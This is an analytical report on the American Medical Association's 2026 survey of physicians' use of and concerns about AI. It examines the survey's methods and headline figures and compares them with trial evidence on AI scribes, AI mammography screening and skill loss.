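# US physicians' concerns about AI and the effects they expect from it: the American Medical Association's 2026 survey

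## How the survey was done and how far its figures can be trusted

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organization of physicians in the United States, brings together more than 190 state and specialty medical societies, publishes the JAMA family of medical journals, and lobbies lawmakers and federal agencies on physicians' behalf. It surveyed 1,081 US physicians about artificial intelligence in August 2023, 1,183 in November 2024, and 1,692 between January 15 and February 2, 2026. The questions cover which AI tools physicians use, how they expect AI to affect patient care, clinical skills and privacy, and what rules and assurances they want before they rely on it. The AMA prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that the software assists a physician.

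The latest results are in the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), a short report from the association's Center for Digital Health and AI. The AMA opened the center in the fall of 2025, and Fierce Healthcare, in *AMA: Physicians' use of AI doubled from 2023 to 2026*, described it as the association's bid to guide AI policy. The AMA campaigns on liability, privacy and oversight, and it already had positions on these subjects when it surveyed physicians about them. In a press release headed "Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor", it distinguished AI as a tool from the practice of medicine.

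The AMA also has a commercial tie to AI. The AMA news article *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) mentions that the JAMA Network agreed in 2025 to supply its journals' content to OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers clinical questions from the medical literature. Summarizing medical research is the most common use of AI in the survey.

The AMA's interests are relevant to which questions it asked, which answers it offered and which number it put in the headline, but they are no reason to think that it miscounted. For instance, physicians who ranked regulations in 2026 had to order seven kinds of additional rules and could not say that they wanted none.

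### Who answered

The respondents had a median of 20 years in practice after residency and spent a median of 35 hours a week on direct patient care. A quarter were in primary care, 20% in hospital-based specialties, 15% in medical specialties and 13% in surgical ones. Most of the rest were pediatricians, psychiatrists and obstetricians. Group practices employed 38% of the respondents and hospitals employed 24%, while 11% practiced alone and 9% worked at medical schools. About 23% owned all or part of their practice.

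Participation was voluntary, and all the results are self-reported. The AMA did not check whether practices had the tools that respondents named.

The AMA did not say what list it drew its 2026 sample from. In 2023 it sampled from its Physician Professional Data file (AMA, 2023), and it used the same file in 2024. That file is a good list to sample from because, according to the AMA, it covers every US physician, member or not. The AMA may well have used it again in 2026, but nobody outside can tell. It also did not publish how many physicians it invited in 2026 or what share of them replied, and it did not mention weighting, which means counting some answers more than others so that the sample resembles the whole profession. The AMA documented its Physician Practice Information survey much more fully, in a separate methods report with sections on pre-testing and on how it built and sampled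 its list.

A federal survey of almost the same size shows how much weighting can change each specialty's share of the results. In the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) paper *2024 National Electronic Health Records Survey public use file national weighted estimates*, surgical specialists and primary care physicians each supplied 619 of the 1,725 questionnaires, or 36%. Surgical specialists make up 19.5% of the office-based and outpatient physicians the survey represents, so NCHS scaled their answers down to that share. It scaled primary care physicians' answers up to 42.7%. The federal survey did not ask about AI, so it does not provide a direct check on the AMA's results.

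The sample size to use is 1,692, the figure in the AMA's report and in the summary of its methods in The ASCO Post's *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption*. TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* gives 2,051. The AMA kept only respondents who were eligible and had answered enough questions, so 2,051 could be a count from before those exclusions, but no AMA document explains it. The TechTarget article also says that 70% of students and residents worry about skill loss, but the survey had asked practicing physicians about their concern for trainees.

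### What the 81% is made of

In its press release the AMA announced that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, more than double the 38% of 2023. O'Reilly called this a "use rate", and The ASCO Post repeated it. The AMA's own chart supports something weaker. The survey listed 17 use cases (named tasks for AI, such as drafting visit notes) and asked physicians which of them they currently incorporate into their practice:

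| Answer | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses at least one listed use case | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| Unsure which use cases the practice offers | not an option | 18% | 9% |
| None | 62% | 34% | 19% |
| Number answering | 1,081 | 1,183 | 1,342 |

The report's methods pages define explicit use as picking at least one named use case, and 72% of physicians did so. The 81% figure adds the 9% who said they did not know what their practice offered. The chart labels this total "any awareness or use", and even that label is generous for the 9%.

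The 2023 questionnaire had no "unsure" option, so physicians who did not know had to guess or tick "none of the above". The most comparable figures over time are therefore 38%, 48% and 72%. The last is 1.9 times the first, so the claim of a doubling is still nearly right.

The timing changes more, because the larger increase came later than the AMA said at the time. The AMA had announced 66% for the 2024 wave, which is 48% plus 18%, and Henry (2025), in *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI*, reported it as a near-doubling in one year. But explicit use rose by ten points between 2023 and 2024, and then by 24 points in the following 14 months.

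Many physicians were unsure whether they used AI, which limits what any self-reported adoption rate can mean. *Opportunities & Tensions* (Lozovatsky, 2025), a slide presentation for the AMA, reports that in the 2024 wave only 32% of respondents were certain that they used AI tools for clinical work and 26% were certain that they did not. The other 42% were not certain either way. Some of the physicians in the "none" row probably use AI built into other software without knowing it.

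The AMA also lengthened the list of use cases from 15 to 17 in 2026, adding patient-facing clinical chatbots and virtual patients for training. The longer list gave physicians more chances to report using AI. But it can't explain much of the rise in reported use, because research summaries were on the list throughout and their use alone rose from 13% to 39% between 2024 and 2026.

### Shrinking base sizes and sampling error

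In 2023 and 2024 the AMA counted only physicians who finished the questionnaire. In 2026 it also counted those who had answered part of it, and, as Fierce Healthcare pointed out, nobody had to answer every question. The base size, meaning the number of people who answered a given question, therefore varies a lot:

| Question in 2026 | Base size (n) | Margin of error if the sample were random |
|---|---|---|
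| Does AI give an advantage in caring for patients? | 1,692 | ±2.4 points |
| Will AI help or harm in various areas? | 1,603 | ±2.4 |
| What matters in adopting a tool? | 1,490 | ±2.5 |
| Which regulations matter most? | 1,419 | ±2.6 |
| Which use cases are in your practice? | 1,342 | ±2.7 |
| How could AI affect burnout? | 1,262 | ±2.8 |
| How do you view patients' own use of AI? | 1,180 | ±2.9 |
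| Will AI lead to a loss of skills? | 1,163 | ±2.9 |
| What kind of evidence do you look for? | 422 | ±4.8 |

The AMA evidently put the follow-up question only to physicians who had picked clinical evidence as one of their most helpful resources, which explains why just 422 answered it. A third of the 1,262 physicians who chose their most helpful resources picked evidence, or about 420 people, so few seem to have dropped out before the follow-up. The 2023 figures match as closely, since 35% of 1,081 physicians picked evidence and 378 answered the follow-up. The follow-up results therefore describe physicians who wanted evidence, not physicians in general.

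The drop to 1,163 respondents on the skill-loss question looks more like physicians leaving the survey partway through. Of those who answered the opening question, 529 (31%) did not answer this one. If everyone was eligible for it, at most 1,163 people completed the whole survey. Under the earlier waves' rule for counting respondents, the 2026 sample would then be about the same size as theirs, not 50% larger.

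The margins in the table come from the standard formula for a percentage near 50 at 95% confidence, 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n). A change between two waves includes error from both, so with samples of this size it has to reach nearly 4 points to be distinguishable from chance. The growth in use since 2024 is well above that. The share of physicians who are more excited than concerned about AI went from 35% to 37%, which could be chance. Figures for subgroups are less precise. The AMA gives separate skill-loss figures for primary care physicians without saying how many of them answered. If they were a quarter of the 1,163, the margin is close to 6 points.

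### Why non-response could matter more

These margins assume a random sample, and the published methods don't show that the AMA had one. The more serious worry is that physicians who care about AI were more likely to answer a survey about it. If AI users were twice as likely as non-users to accept the invitation, a true adoption rate of 56% would appear as 72%, whether 1,700 or 17,000 physicians responded. The factor of two is hypothetical, but without a response rate there is no good way to rule it out.

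Technology enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer the 2023 survey. When the AMA asked physicians to compare themselves with others in their specialty, 49% said they adopt new technology before most of their peers, while 14% called themselves skeptics or among the last to adopt. Part of this difference is presumably due to physicians describing themselves flatteringly.

In the 2023 survey, 76% of early adopters of new technology saw an advantage in AI for patient care, against 55% of other physicians. If early adopters are 30% of the profession, a representative sample would have put the overall figure at about 61% instead of 65%. Over-representing them would therefore shift the results on general attitudes by a few points without reversing them. It could distort the adoption rate more, since people who like new technology are the ones who adopt it. The AMA lists orientation toward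 innovation among the subjects of the 2026 questionnaire but published no result, so the same check isn't possible for 2026.

Missing answers add further uncertainty. Answers to the question about use cases are missing for 350 of the 1,692 respondents. The rate of AI use in the full sample would be 57% if none of these 350 used AI and 78% if all of them did. Both extremes are very unlikely, but they are much further apart than a reader would expect from the 2.7 points of sampling error.

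Partial responses also make the 2026 results harder to compare with those of earlier waves. The 2026 results for widely answered questions include physicians who quit partway through, while the 2023 and 2024 results do not. People who finish a whole questionnaire on AI are probably more interested in the subject than those who quit, so including partial responses should, if anything, have made the 2026 sample look less favorable toward AI than the earlier ones. It looked modestly more favorable instead, which makes the improvement in general attitudes slightly more believable.

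The mix of respondents also changed slightly. Practice owners fell from 28% of the sample in 2023 to 26% in 2024 and 23% in 2026. Primary care physicians fell from 39% to 25%, though much of that drop may be because the AMA listed pediatricians, 10% of the sample, separately in 2026. In 2023, owners and non-owners had similar views of AI, as did primary care physicians and specialists, so these changes are a small concern compared with the missing response rate.

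### Results missing from the 2026 report

In 2023 and 2024 the AMA asked whether AI would help or harm in 20 areas and published results for all of them. The 2026 chart shows ten areas. Those it leaves out include patient safety, health equity, care coordination, personalized care and operating costs.

In 2023 and 2024, physicians were fairly hopeful about AI's effect on patient safety and lukewarm about its effect on health equity. In 2023, 56% expected AI to help patient safety and 21% expected it to hurt. The share expecting it to help was again 56% in 2024, according to Lozovatsky's slides. For health equity, 35% expected AI to help and 21% expected it to hurt in 2023, and the share expecting it to help slipped to 33% a year later. The AMA lists equity among the subjects of the 2026 questionnaire, so it presumably has results that it did not publish. It is less clear whether the AMA asked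 about patient safety again. This gap is odd because respondents put validated safety at the top of their requirements for adopting a tool.

The gap also limits one of the report's main findings, that patient privacy is the only area in which more physicians expect harm than help. This is true of the ten areas on the chart and may be true of the other ten, since in 2023 more physicians expected help than harm in each of those.

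Physicians rated 21 factors they might look for in an AI tool, but the report similarly charts only four. The AMA also changed the list of regulations it asked physicians to rank, which makes those results harder to compare with 2024's.

### How other physician surveys compare

The survey closest in timing to the AMA's was run by Doximity, an online network for US medical professionals that offers its own AI tools. It surveyed 3,151 of its physician members in two rounds and found that use of AI in practice rose from 47% in March and April 2025 to 63% between November 2025 and January 2026. The second round overlapped with the AMA's survey, so the gap between Doximity's 63% and the AMA's 72% needs explaining.

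Wording probably explains some of the difference between the two surveys. Doximity asked physicians whether they were currently using AI, while the AMA showed them a list of 17 tasks, and seeing a list reminds people of uses they might not have thought of as AI, such as translation. The samples also differ, since Doximity's covered 15 specialties and did not include radiology, emergency medicine or general surgery. The surveys' figures for particular tasks are close. Doximity found 35% using AI to search the literature and 29% using voice-based documentation tools, while the AMA found 39% using research summaries and 28% using AI to document visits and billing. Doximity warns that its sample is not population-based and may not generalize. The same caution applies to the AMA's figures until the AMA publishes how it recruited respondents.

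Use has kept growing since the AMA's fieldwork. Doximity's winter figures imply that about 47% of physicians were using AI daily (74% of the 63% who used it at all). *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains* (Hughes, 2026) reported that more than 65% used it daily or weekly by August 2026, and in November *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that more than half used it every day. The AMA's 72% is now ten months old and very likely understates use in December 2026, whatever its bias was in January.

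Usage records also provide evidence that does not depend on physicians' own reports. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an October 2026 JAMA study of records from OpenEvidence, whose monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. The count includes nurse practitioners and physician assistants, so it cannot be converted into an adoption rate for physicians. But the growth makes it hard to believe that the surge in research summaries merely reflects who answered the AMA's survey.

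The nearest comparison for physicians' general mood about AI is the Texas Medical Association's 2025 survey, which Pierce set beside the AMA's results in *AI Use Among Physicians Has Doubled, AMA Survey Finds*. In the Texas survey, 56% of the state's physicians expected AI to have both good and bad effects on health care. In the AMA's survey, 40% were equally excited and concerned. The 16-point gap means little because the questions were different, and a physician who expects some bad effects can still be mostly excited. Both surveys found a large group with mixed views.

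The Texas survey was the association's first to ask about AI. Pierce (2025) reported in *Digital Dilemma* that ambient scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the note, were the most used tool. That is consistent with the AMA's 2024 wave, when documentation was still the most common use and research summaries had not yet become popular. The Texas association also uses its surveys as the AMA does. West reports in *Keep AI in Health Care Physician-Centered, TMA Cautions Feds* that it drew on a member survey when it wrote to the federal government about AI in clinical care.

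Patient privacy was physicians' top concern in the AMA's survey, but in Doximity's it was the accuracy and reliability of AI output, which 71% of physicians named as a barrier or concern and which ranked first in every age group and all 15 specialties. The AMA's list of areas where AI might help or harm includes diagnostic ability and clinical outcomes, but it has no item for whether the output is correct. Privacy might not have ranked first if the AMA had asked about accuracy.

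## Expected effects on patient care and on physicians' work

The AMA asked physicians three questions about AI's benefits: whether AI gives them an advantage in caring for patients, how they expect it to affect particular parts of medicine, and how they feel about the prospect of using more of it. The answers to the three questions changed by very different amounts, though O'Reilly summed up the results as growing confidence.

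### Present advantage and mixed feelings

The AMA asked physicians, in the present tense, how much of an advantage AI tools give to their "ability to care for your patients", with five answers from a definite advantage to a definite disadvantage. The question about feelings was instead about the future, specifically "the potential increased use of AI in your professional life".

| Answer | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
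|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives a definite or some advantage in patient care | 65% | 69% | 76% |
| More excited than concerned | 30% | 35% | 37% |
| Equally excited and concerned | 41% | 40% | 40% |
| More concerned than excited | 29% | 25% | 23% |

The last figure for 2026 is the remainder after subtracting the other two answers. The first row comes from the 2026 report. A year earlier, the AMA printed slightly lower totals, 68% for 2024 and 63% for 2023. Rounding can explain the difference for 2024, but the AMA has not explained the two-point difference for 2023.

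In 2024, 28% of physicians saw a definite advantage in AI (up from 22% in 2023), 40% saw "some advantage", 23% saw no difference and 9% saw a disadvantage. For 2026, the AMA published only the total share who saw an advantage, so it is unclear whether those who have come to see one since 2024 consider it large or slight.

In 2023, 65% of physicians reported an advantage from AI but only 38% used it for any of the listed tasks, so at least 27% can't have been describing their own experience of using AI for those tasks, despite the present tense. By 2026, 76% reported an advantage and 72% used AI for at least one listed task. The 2026 answer is more informative because the share of physicians who had used AI for these tasks had nearly doubled.

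Physicians can think that AI helps their patients today and still be uneasy about having more of it. In the 2026 survey, 76% of respondents saw an advantage in AI but only 37% were more excited than concerned, so at least 39% saw an advantage and were not more excited than concerned. Many of physicians' worries have little to do with whether the tools work. More physicians expect AI to harm patient privacy than to help it, and most worry about the skills of trainees.

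Some physicians probably moved into and out of the middle group even though its share held steady at 40%. Between 2023 and 2026, the concerned group shrank by six points and the excited group grew by seven. That would happen if some physicians moved from the concerned group to the middle while about as many moved from the middle to the excited group, but the AMA published no data that follow the same physicians over time. The middle group also includes both physicians with strong hopes and strong fears and those with little of either, because the survey gave indifferent physicians no better answer to choose.

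### The ten factors

In the 2026 survey, physicians rated how AI would affect each of ten factors on a scale from 1 (very harmful) to 5 (very helpful). The AMA counted a 4 or 5 as helpful and printed percentages for only some of the factors. The table leaves out patient privacy and the patient-physician relationship. Physicians expected AI's effect on that relationship to be slightly positive on balance.

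| Factor | Helpful, 2023 | Helpful, 2024 | Helpful, 2026 | Harmful, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work efficiency | 69% | 75% | 78% | 7% |
| Diagnostic ability | 72% | 72% | 74% | 11% |
| Cognitive overload | 40% | 48% | 64% | not printed |
| Clinical outcomes | 61% | 62% | not printed | not printed |
| Patient convenience | 56% | 57% | not printed | not printed |
| Stress and burnout | 44% | 54% | not printed | 13% |
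| Value-based care (payment tied to results) | 49% | 50% | not printed | not printed |
| Revenue | 49% | 54% | not printed | not printed |

The 64% for cognitive overload is inferred from a note on the AMA's chart about a rise from 48% to 64%. The note almost certainly refers to cognitive overload, because that was the only one of the 20 factors in the 2024 survey at 48%.

Most of the growth in physicians' optimism concerns the burden of their work. The share who expect AI to help with cognitive overload rose by 24 points in under three years, and the share who expect it to help with stress and burnout rose by ten points between 2023 and 2024. Lozovatsky counted statistically significant increases in nine of the 20 factors in that first year. Physicians already had high hopes for diagnostic ability in 2023, and the two-point rise since then could be chance.

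The share of physicians who expect AI to help clinical outcomes (how patients fare) also seems to have barely changed. The AMA appears to have sorted its 2026 chart from most to least helpful, and it listed clinical outcomes just below cognitive overload. If so, the share was at most 64% in 2026, compared with 62% in 2024.

The scale doesn't measure the size of the expected benefit. A physician who expects to save five minutes a day and one who expects to save two hours could both choose "somewhat helpful". So a trial that finds a small benefit doesn't contradict the 78% who expect AI to help with work efficiency, though it may disappoint many of them.

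### Expectations about burnout

In a separate question, the AMA asked physicians to tick all the ways in which AI "could affect physician wellbeing and burnout". Of those asked, 73% ticked reduced administrative workload through automation, and 70% ticked offloading or replacing some clinical tasks. The AMA labeled the chart as showing that physicians expect these shifts "will improve" wellbeing and burnout. That is a stronger claim than the one physicians agreed to, because someone can believe that automation could cut paperwork but doubt that it will do so in their own clinic.

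The AMA published only these two answers from the list, so readers can't tell whether the list also included ways AI might make burnout worse. In the ten-factor question, 13% of physicians expected AI to worsen stress and burnout, which is a better guide to how common that fear is.

Administrative relief was already the main hope for AI in the AMA's earlier surveys. When the AMA asked physicians in 2024 to name AI's biggest opportunity amid workforce shortages and burnout, 57% chose reducing administrative burdens and 18% chose adding to physicians' capacity, nearly the same as the year before. The administrative burden is large. Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, cite a time-and-motion study in which physicians spent 49.2% of their office day on electronic records and desk work and 27% face to face with patients.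 The physicians spent another hour or two on records each evening.

### How much time ambient scribes save

Ambient scribes provide the best test of these expectations because researchers have run randomized trials of them. On average, the scribes save a small amount of time.

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to use one of two AI scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or to write notes as usual for two months. The main outcome was the time physicians spent in their notes, measured from computer logs. Compared with the control group, that time fell by 9.5% with Nabla (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). With DAX Copilot it fell by 1.7%, which is indistinguishable from no change.

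Physicians in this trial used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so the averages include many visits in which the scribe could not have saved any time. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports a smaller trial at the University of Wisconsin, in which 66 practitioners, 48 of them physicians, joined in three randomly assigned waves. They used the scribe, made by Abridge, much more often, for a median of 71% of notes, and it saved them about 20 minutes of note-writing per eight-hour day. It also seemed to reduce work outside working hours, but that result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of observations, which they attributed to their data processing.

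The largest of these comparisons, which was not randomized, tracked more than 1,800 clinicians who adopted scribes and 6,770 who did not, at five US hospitals over more than two years. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, adopters spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation than the comparison group, a reduction of 10%. Their total time in the electronic health record (EHR) fell by 13 minutes, or 3%, and their after-hours time in it did not differ significantly. NEJM Clinician reports the same result as about two minutes saved per hour of clinical care. Before adopting scribes, primary care clinicians spent about an hour in the EHR for each hour of care.

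Clinicians who used an AI scribe in more than half of their visits saved three times as much documentation time, but only 32% of adopters used it that often. Those clinicians chose to use it heavily, presumably in part because it suited their patients and their way of working, so other adopters might not save as much time by using it more.

Adopters spent some of the saved time seeing more patients, adding half a visit a week, worth $167 a month per clinician. The increase is small, but it suggests how AI could save time without lightening clinicians' workload, since a health system can fill the time it frees.

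### Perceived and measured savings

The AMA survey relies on physicians' own judgment of what AI does for them. In one study of AI scribes, such judgments matched computer logs poorly.

*Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) covers 310 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, who chose to adopt a scribe in the winter of 2024–25. Of the 252 who answered a survey, 86.5% thought the scribe had reduced their documentation time. In the logs, average documentation time did fall, from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour, though the study had no control group. But physicians who reported larger savings had not reliably saved more time. A physician whose time had not changed had a 31% predicted chance of reporting that the scribe "significantly" reduced it, compared with 42% for a physician who had saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour.

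A pilot in another medical group, described in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, had a similar mismatch. Logs showed that users saved 13.6 minutes a day on note-writing, or a little over an hour in a five-day week, while most participants reported saving hours a week outside clinic. The comparison is rough because the log analysis, unlike the survey, included only heavy users.

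These studies are a reason to be cautious about the 76% who see an advantage in patient care, though they don't show that the advantage is imaginary. The San Francisco researchers suggest that a scribe may feel like a time-saver because physicians no longer have to remember the conversation until they can write it down, which would be a real benefit even if it saved no time. But if physicians misjudge how many minutes they spend typing, they are unlikely to judge better whether AI improves their diagnoses, where feedback is slower and often never arrives.

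### Burnout and mental load

Burnout improves more than the time savings would suggest. However, the most striking figures come from studies without a control group, so it is unclear how burnout would have changed without a scribe. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of participants with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. Novelty could explain part of the drop over such a short period.

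The randomized trials found effects in the same direction, but smaller. In the trial of DAX and Nabla, physicians with either scribe improved nearly 3 points more than the control group on a wellbeing scale with a 40-point range. Their exhaustion scores fell by 0.32 points with DAX and 0.23 with Nabla on a scale from 0 to 4, though the Nabla result could be due to chance. Both measures were secondary outcomes, and the researchers called for larger trials to confirm the results.

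Burnout was a main outcome of the Wisconsin trial. Afshar and Baumann report that the share of practitioners with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that the scribe lowered exhaustion by an estimated 0.44 points. The trial's other main outcome, professional fulfillment, did not improve by a statistically significant amount.

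In a third randomized trial, *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), 160 volunteer clinicians tried two scribes in random order. Personal and work-related burnout fell with both, and after-hours work was largely unaffected. Since every participant had a scribe, the trial can compare the two products but can't show how much of the fall in burnout the scribes caused.

Time savings are probably not the main cause of the improvement in wellbeing. DAX users' wellbeing improved about as much as Nabla users' did, even though only the Nabla group clearly saved time. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the five-hospital study, also thinks the time savings are "unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout". Lower mental effort is a plausible explanation. Participants' expectations could also have influenced the results, because they knew whether they had a scribe,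 many had volunteered out of interest, and they rated their own burnout.

In August 2026, Gong and colleagues pooled evidence on AI scribes from 21 studies with 2,885 health professionals. They rated the evidence that scribes reduce cognitive workload as moderate certainty and the evidence that they reduce burnout as low certainty. Work exhaustion fell by an average of 0.35 points across three studies. But the effect in a new clinic would probably be somewhere between a drop of 1.03 points and a rise of 0.33, so a hospital that buys a scribe could see no improvement. Most of the studies followed volunteers for three months or less.

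The same review offers less support for the expectation, held by 64% of physicians, that AI will help with cognitive overload. Scribes reduced time pressure and effort, but they did not significantly reduce mental demand, which is probably the measure closest to what the AMA asked about. For AI that reads images or issues alerts, the results were mixed, and workload rose in some studies. One tool improved radiologists' detection of prostate cancer on MRI but did not reduce their workload. A model that predicts sepsis in children increased both perceived workload and alert fatigue, the tendency to tune out warnings when there are too many.

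Gong and colleagues suggest that AI may replace the work of writing notes with the work of checking them. None of the studies they included measured this directly, but it is consistent with the trial of DAX and Nabla, in which physicians reported that both scribes "occasionally" made clinically significant errors. Checking every note carefully takes up some of the time the scribe saves, but a physician who doesn't do so will eventually sign a note with a serious mistake in it.

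### Better detection of breast cancer

The strongest evidence on diagnostic ability comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the control group. In the AI group, AI determined whether a mammogram needed one radiologist or two and helped them find suspicious areas.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women who did not have cancer, so AI found more cancers without causing more false alarms. The gain was in invasive cancers, which is reassuring because a screening method can also raise its detection rate by finding more very early growths that might never have caused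 harm.

The main outcome was interval cancers, which are found between screenings, often because screening missed them. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, though Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) presents the difference as a 12% reduction. The difference is about 11 cancers among roughly 53,000 women, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they did.

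AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist who commented on the trial for Science Media Centre Spain, considers this reduction highly relevant given the shortage of specialists. He also notes that the trial tested one AI system with one type of machine in one country, and that the radiologists had moderate to high experience. The workload result is especially hard to apply to the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so there is no routine second reading to eliminate.

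The trial therefore shows a clear benefit for detection, but it is too early to know whether fewer women die, which is the clinical outcome that ultimately matters here. The trial also supports physicians' hopes only for software that reads mammograms. Physicians in the AMA survey mostly use AI for other tasks, such as research summaries, notes and discharge instructions. Those are mainly work for language models, which the trial did not test.

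### What physicians ask AI

The October 2026 study of OpenEvidence records shows what clinicians want from such a model. According to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), 952,008 clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, sent about 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026. The researchers used a language model to sort the questions by purpose and topic.

According to Harvard Medical School, 51.9% of physicians' questions concerned clinical decisions. Of all the questions, about a third were about treatment and management, the largest share, and only 13.9% were about diagnosis. In the AMA survey, however, diagnostic ability ranked second only to work efficiency among the expected benefits. Physicians may have been thinking of AI that reads images when they rated diagnostic ability. Or they may expect help with diagnosis mostly in rare, difficult cases, where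 a few good answers would matter more than their share of the questions suggests.

*OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language commentary for physicians, notes that most published evaluations of these tools test diagnosis or exam questions. Much less is known about how reliably the tools choose a treatment or dose, which is closer to what physicians ask about.

Physicians also often ask about fields other than their own, with such questions making up between 35% and 88% of the total, depending on the specialty. The highest share was in emergency medicine, where it is less concerning because these physicians routinely treat conditions that other specialties also cover, such as heart attacks and broken bones. Physicians have the most to gain from AI on unfamiliar subjects, but they are also least able to notice wrong answers there.

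Each month, 90% of active users came back the next month, which suggests that clinicians find the answers useful. This measures satisfaction, and the scribe studies show that satisfaction can differ greatly from measured benefit. Three of the authors work for OpenEvidence, so the framing calls for some caution, though simple counts are less of a concern.

The study did not measure whether the answers were correct, changed what physicians did, or helped patients. Anupam Jena, its corresponding author, says there is still little information about the effect on patients. Physicians within ten years of graduation were the heaviest users relative to their numbers, and they are also the group most worried about losing their own skills.

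## Loss of clinical skills

Deskilling is the loss of a clinical ability through reliance on a tool. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses the word only for skills that someone once had. It describes deskilling as the easiest kind of harm to notice and repair, because performance falls below an earlier standard and renewed practice can restore it. Residents who have had AI from the start may never acquire the skill. *Flight rules for clinical AI*, which applies lessons from aviation to medicine, calls this "never skilling" and treats it as the more fundamental concern for younger clinicians. It is also harder to detect, because there is no earlier performance to compare with.

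Losing skills is different from over-trusting a tool on a particular case, which researchers call automation bias. A radiologist who accepts a wrong AI reading today may still be fully able to read the scan alone. Over-trust can also harm a patient on the first day of use, whereas skills take time to fade. The two problems are connected, since a physician who always accepts AI's answer gets little practice at finding one.

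### Whose skills physicians worry about

The AMA asked physicians to rate their concern that AI will lead to "loss of skills" in three groups, from 1 (not at all concerned) to 5 (very concerned). For students and residents, the phrase must mostly refer to skills they have not yet learned.

| Whose skills | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current students and residents | 24% | 46% | 70% |
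| Colleagues | 21% | 19% | 40% |
| Oneself | 16% | 12% | 28% |

The most widely quoted figure is the 88% of physicians who, according to the AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, are concerned about potential skill loss. The full report describes them as "very, somewhat, or mildly" concerned. The AMA does not explain the figure, which matches none of the rows above. It describes ratings of 4 and 5 as "somewhat" and "very" concerned, so "mildly" presumably means a 3. The 88% is probably the share who gave at least a 3 to at least one group.

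If so, mildly concerned physicians account for at most 18 points of the 88%, because at least 70% rated their concern about someone's skills at 4 or 5. The bigger problem is that the 88% doesn't show whose skills physicians are worried about. It includes physicians who worry about residents' skills but not at all about their own. eMarketer's *81% of doctors report AI use, but 'deskilling' is a top concern* called deskilling the "top risk" physicians cited, but the AMA did not ask them to rank skill loss against other risks.

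In a second survey, Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, 77% of doctors were concerned about "deskilling" from over-reliance on AI. The published chart does not specify whose skills. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, took the result to mean that doctors worry about losing their own, which would seem to contradict the AMA's 28% for physicians' own skills. But 77% is much closer to the AMA's figure for trainees. The survey covered only 355 clinicians, some of them nurses, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients*.

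The AMA first asked its question in 2026, so there is no trend to report. Vaidya mentions that physicians in a survey published in November were also concerned about AI's effect on newer employees, which suggests that the worry has persisted.

Physicians with less than ten years in practice were more concerned about their own skills (35%) than those with more than 30 years (21%). The AMA did not publish the sizes of these groups, but the difference is probably real, because even with only 200 physicians in each, chance would rarely produce a gap above 9 points. Primary care physicians (34%) were also more concerned than those in medical specialties (25%) and surgical ones (24%), but those gaps are close to what chance could produce.

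### Why physicians worry more about others

Respondents worry more about trainees' skills than about their own. Much of that gap probably reflects good judgment, because most respondents built up their clinical skills long before these AI tools existed. The physician Rachael Bedard writes in *AI made me a better doctor. It may be making doctors-in-training worse* (2026), an essay in The Straits Times, that she is confident in her own mastery of what doctors do but anxious about her students and residents. Early-career physicians are closer to the trainees' position, and they are more worried about losing their own skills.

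This explanation works less well for colleagues, who are mostly practicing physicians like the respondents. If everyone judged accurately, concern about colleagues and about oneself should be similar, but 40% are concerned about colleagues and 28% about themselves. Some of that difference could be reasonable, because a physician who expects one colleague in ten to lose skills can be concerned about colleagues without being concerned about herself. A tendency to see oneself as an exception probably contributes too, though the 12-point gap it might explain is much smaller than the 30-point gap between trainees and colleagues.

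Physicians' confidence in their own skills is weak evidence that those skills are not declining. Users of AI scribes could not reliably tell how much time they had saved, and a gradual decline in ability should be harder to notice than a change in time spent.

### Colonoscopy without AI after routine use

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on the video while the physician inspects the bowel. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the physician finds at least one adenoma. Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer.

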